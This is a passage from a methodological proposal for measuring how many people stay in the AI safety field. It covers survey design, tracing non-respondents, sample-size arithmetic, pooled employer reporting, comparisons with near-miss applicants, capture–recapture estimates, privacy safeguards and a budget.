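1. What was your main activity on 1 March 2028? (Each person sees their own follow-up date.) Choose one: the same job, grant or degree as on your last form; a different job or grant in AI safety; full-time study; work that mainly makes AI more capable; work outside AI safety and AI capabilities; between jobs or grants. If you are on leave and your employer is holding your post open, choose the job.
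2. When did this activity begin? Please also list any other jobs, grants, degrees or gaps since your last form, with the month and year that each began and ended.
3. Do you intend more than half of your working time in it to reduce serious risks from AI? (Yes, no, unsure)
4. Who pays you to do it? (An employer, a grant or stipend, a university, nobody)
5. If you are between jobs or grants, when did your last paid AI safety work end, and have you accepted an offer of more?
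6. Which email address will still reach you in two years?

The study can then classify the answers using the definitions of the AI safety workforce given earlier:

| Main activity | In the field? |
|---|---|
| Same job, grant or degree | Yes, if the work is still paid and still mainly about reducing risk |
| Different AI safety job or grant | Yes, if someone pays for it |
| Full-time study | Yes, if it is funded and mainly about AI safety |
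| Capabilities work | No |
| Work outside both areas | No |
| Between jobs or grants | Undecided until six months after the last paid safety work ended |

Question 3 identifies people whose employer has moved them to other work without changing their job title. If many people answer "unsure", the researchers should publish the rate both with and without them. The form has no question about why people left, because the subject is sensitive and some people would abandon the form. The researchers can invite leavers to a separate interview after recording their exit.

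A small payment raises survey response rates, even among well-paid people. NCSES's *SF-83-1 Supporting Statement (Part A) for the 2023 Survey of Doctorate Recipients* reports a 2021 experiment in which the agency offered people nothing, $10 or $30. Response rates were significantly lower in the groups offered less than $30. The median full-time salary among respondents was $116,000.

Paying in advance may also work better than paying afterwards. In 2003 NCSES found that sending a $30 cheque with the request worked better than promising $50 on completion. A survey of high-school students found the opposite when the later payment was an instant electronic gift card, so NCSES planned to test both methods again in 2023.

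### Step three: trace the people who don't answer

NCSES sends people up to 11 letters and seven emails over about six months, and also telephones them. About a third still don't answer. Researchers surveying the AI safety workforce should expect something similar and set aside time to look for those who don't answer.

Kairos has already done a search of this kind. It had an AI agent look for past participants who now had full-time AI safety jobs, then its staff checked each person and confirmed about 80. Kairos only needed to count successes, but a retention study also has to separate people who have left from people the researchers couldn't find.

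The study can measure how often profiles mislead by looking up people who did answer the form. Suppose the search correctly places 90% of stayers in the field, but also places 30% of leavers there because their profiles are out of date. Then:

True share in the field = (share who appear to be in the field − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30)

If 120 of 200 non-respondents (60%) appear to be in the field, the corrected share is 50%, or 100 people. This assumes profiles are equally reliable for people who answer and people who don't. To check, staff could pick 50 non-respondents at random and try much harder to reach them, by telephone and through the contacts they named. A second attempt of this kind sharply lowered Giving What We Can's estimate of how many pledgers were still giving.

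To save effort, NCSES removed 6,684 people from its 2023 sample because they had not answered any of the previous two or three surveys. It gives extra weight to respondents who resemble the missing people in characteristics such as field and year of degree, which works only if people who share those characteristics have had similar careers. Removing people this way would be harmful in a retention study. Those who never answer may well be the ones who left, so they should stay on the list until the end.

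### How many people to follow

With 600 people and an annual exit rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error after one year is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 600) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

Comparing two groups takes more people. A funder might want to know whether people on short grants leave faster than people in permanent jobs. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

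7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 15% after one year takes about 680 people per group. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time, so it would need six cohorts to fill one group even if all of them entered the field. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16, would need about 50 cohorts. Programmes therefore have to pool their data.

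Following people for longer also helps, because the gap between the groups widens. The table assumes that exit rates stay constant and that the study classifies everyone.

| Length of follow-up | Retention at 10% a year | 95% margin with 600 people | Equivalent range for annual exit | People per group to tell 10% from 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 2.4 points | 7.6% to 12.4% | 680 |
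| 2 years | 81% | 3.1 points | 8.3% to 11.8% | 360 |
| 3 years | 73% | 3.6 points | 8.6% to 11.5% | 260 |

These margins are somewhat too narrow because people from the same programme may leave together, for example when a funder stops paying for their kind of research. If the 600 people came from 20 programmes of 30, and programme membership explained only 2% of the variation in who left, they would provide as much information as about 380 unrelated people. The one-year margin would grow to 3.0 points.

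Finding missing participants can matter more than any of this. If the study can't classify 60 of its 600 participants, finding those 60 improves the estimate more than enrolling several hundred others.

### Step four: publish the rate with everything needed to check it

Suppose that after a year 390 of the 600 have answered, staff have traced another 150, and 60 are still missing. Of the 540 people classified, 54 have left the field. The study should report an exit rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of 7.5% to 12.5%, a response rate of 65%, and a possible range of 9% to 19% depending on how many of the missing 60 have left. It should also say how many people refused consent at the start, since nobody will know what became of them.

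The definitions and the method of analysis should be public before the first form goes out.

If enrolment takes all of 2027, everyone will have passed the two-year mark by the end of 2029, but only those who joined in January 2027 will be near three years. The 2029 report can use the Kaplan–Meier method to include the early part of the third year. A three-year rate for the whole group can't be calculated until the end of 2030.

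### Why publication records are not enough

Tracking people through their publications would take less work, as it needs no forms or consent. Kwiek and Szymula followed more than 375,000 scientists in Scopus, a database of academic publications. They used publishing as a proxy for academic employment because no global data existed on who leaves academic jobs.

The dataset was large enough to show differences that a small study would miss. Among biologists who first published in 2000, 58% of women and 49% of men had stopped publishing within ten years, while in physics the figures were 48% and 47%. A study would need about 410 people of each sex to detect a gap the size of the one in biology.

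But the method is slow. Researchers can go a year or more without publishing a paper, so Kwiek and Szymula counted someone as having left only after about four years without one. With the same waiting period, a study of people entering AI safety in 2027 would have almost no results by 2029.

Measuring retention by publications in Scopus would also misclassify many safety workers. Kwiek and Szymula caution that their definition of staying in science leaves out work in companies and governments, even when that work depends on research experience. A researcher who tests AI models for a government institute may write mostly confidential reports, and another may join a company that keeps its safety methods secret from competitors. Both would seem to have left. Operations and policy staff may never publish at all, and much AI safety research appears in blog posts that Scopus does not index.

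Publication records would also wrongly count some people as having stayed, because capabilities researchers publish too. Suppose that out of 100 safety researchers, 10 leave for unrelated jobs and stop publishing, five move to capabilities work and keep publishing, and 15 move to safety jobs where they can't publish. The true exit rate is 15%, but publication records would give 25%. A recent safety paper is still useful in tracing someone, since it shows that they were doing the work not long ago, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they have left.

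### Adding pooled totals from employers

Employers know about departures that a list of new entrants misses, such as those of people who joined the field years ago. They may be more willing to share numbers if nobody can trace the numbers back to them. Each year, employers could send a neutral party, such as a university survey centre, five measures for their safety staff: average headcount, arrivals, departures, departures by destination, and transfers to other work inside the organisation. The neutral party would publish only the totals across all employers.

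Suppose 12 employers have a combined average of 400 safety staff and report 80 departures. Of those who left, 40 went to other safety jobs, 24 left the field and 16 went to unknown destinations. Another eight people moved to capabilities work without changing employer. Turnover is 80 ÷ 400, or 20%. The field exit rate is (24 + 8) ÷ 400, or 8%, if none of the 16 unknowns left the field, and 12% if all of them did.

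Moves between participating employers can be used to check the reported destinations. If the employers together report 30 departures to one another but only 20 arrivals from one another, some of the destinations are wrong.

Totals can still reveal an individual employer's numbers. If only two employers take part, each could subtract its own numbers to find the other's, and if one employer joins between two reports, the change in the totals might reveal its numbers. It would be reasonable to publish totals only when at least five employers take part and none has more than half the combined staff, and to compare years using only employers that reported in both.

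The study's main weakness is that employers with high turnover may decline to join. Funders can require reports from the nonprofits they support, but not from Anthropic or OpenAI. For staff at those companies, the study will depend mostly on the individual forms.

### Comparing applicants who just missed a place

To find out whether a training programme affected its fellows' careers, a study can compare the fellows with applicants who were almost accepted.

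*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) used this design with grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), comparing scientists whose proposals fell just below the funding threshold with those just above it. One near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. Those who persevered later published higher-impact work than the narrow winners. Scientists who leave the NIH system may still work in science, though, with funding from elsewhere or at a company.

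MATS has the records to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. This suggests that the two groups are often similar, although rejected applicants never received these later ratings. Each group of mentors ranked its own applicants, so the study should compare people who applied to the same group.

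The right measure is the share of everyone in each group who is working in AI safety after three years. Comparing only those who found safety jobs would be misleading, because people who enter the field after a rejection may be unusually determined. With 120 people in one group and 63 in the other, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% would take about 290 people in each group. Limiting the comparison to people close to the cutoff would make the groups even smaller, which is another reason to pool programmes.

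Some rejected applicants reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the 2,200 applicants had applied before. A study comparing accepted and rejected applicants should keep people in the group set by their first decision and record any later admission. Moving successful reapplicants into the accepted group would remove some of the most persistent people from the rejected group.

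### Estimating how many people both lists miss

No list of the workforce will be complete, but two overlapping lists can show roughly how many people are on neither. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked.

Suppose one list, from programmes and grants, has 200 people who are in AI safety today. Another, built separately from staff pages and the authors of safety papers, has 150, and 60 people are on both. Of the 150 people on the second list, 60 (40%) are also on the first, so the first list appears to cover about 40% of the workforce:

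Estimated workforce = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The two lists together include 290 different people, so about 210 of the estimated 500 are on neither. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 420 to 580.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here because training programmes help people get the jobs that put them on staff pages. This would make the estimate too low. If 30% of the people on the first list were on the second, but only 18% of everyone else was, the true workforce would be 700. Missed matches would make the estimate too high. If the study failed to match ten of the people who were on both lists, the overlap would fall to 50 and the estimate would rise to 600.

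It helps to make separate estimates for groups such as academics, company staff and independent researchers, since people within a group are more alike. But the estimates will still leave out anyone who could never appear on either list, such as a government researcher whose job is secret. Capture–recapture also estimates only how many people are missing from both lists, and those people may leave at a different rate from the people listed.

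### Privacy, cost and independence

People are more likely to answer honestly if doing so can't hurt them. A researcher who has moved to capabilities work may want a safety grant one day, so the study team should promise never to show individual answers to programmes, employers or funders. NCSES stores names and addresses in a separate database from survey answers and links the two by a code number. The team behind an AI safety study should do the same, avoid publishing results for groups of fewer than about ten people, and delete the contact details when follow-up ends. If someone withdraws, the team should stop contacting and searching for them, and treat their record as censored from that date.

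NCSES expected its 2023 survey to cost about $12.0 million, or $96 for each person in the sample. At that price, four rounds with 600 people would cost $230,000, but a small study has fewer people over whom to spread its fixed costs. A rough budget would be:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Half-time coordinator for four years, at a full-time salary of $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Payments of $30 to 600 people, four times | $72,000 |
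| Tracing 210 people in each round, at half an hour each and $50 an hour | $21,000 |
| Statistical analysis and outside review | $100,000 |
| Total | $493,000 |

Adding 800 people would allow a comparison of two groups of about 700, and would cost about $124,000 more in payments and tracing. Even the larger version would cost less than 1% of the $70 million or more that has gone into AI safety talent programmes.

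Training programmes should not run the study, because a low retention rate could cost them money. Kairos has the same conflict, as it runs several programmes. The programmes' funders have a milder conflict, since the results could make their past grants look like mistakes. They can still pay for the study if someone else collects and analyses the data. NCSES uses an outside research organisation, and NORC's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* describes how NORC finds doctorate holders around the world and monitors data quality as responses come in.

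A university survey centre or a firm like NORC would know how to track people over time but probably not how to tell safety research from capabilities research. A small panel from the field could write the rules for classifying jobs and settle difficult cases using descriptions that omit the person's name and training programme. The contract should pay for all four years in advance and require publication whatever the result. Programmes and funders could correct factual errors in a draft but should not be able to delay publication.
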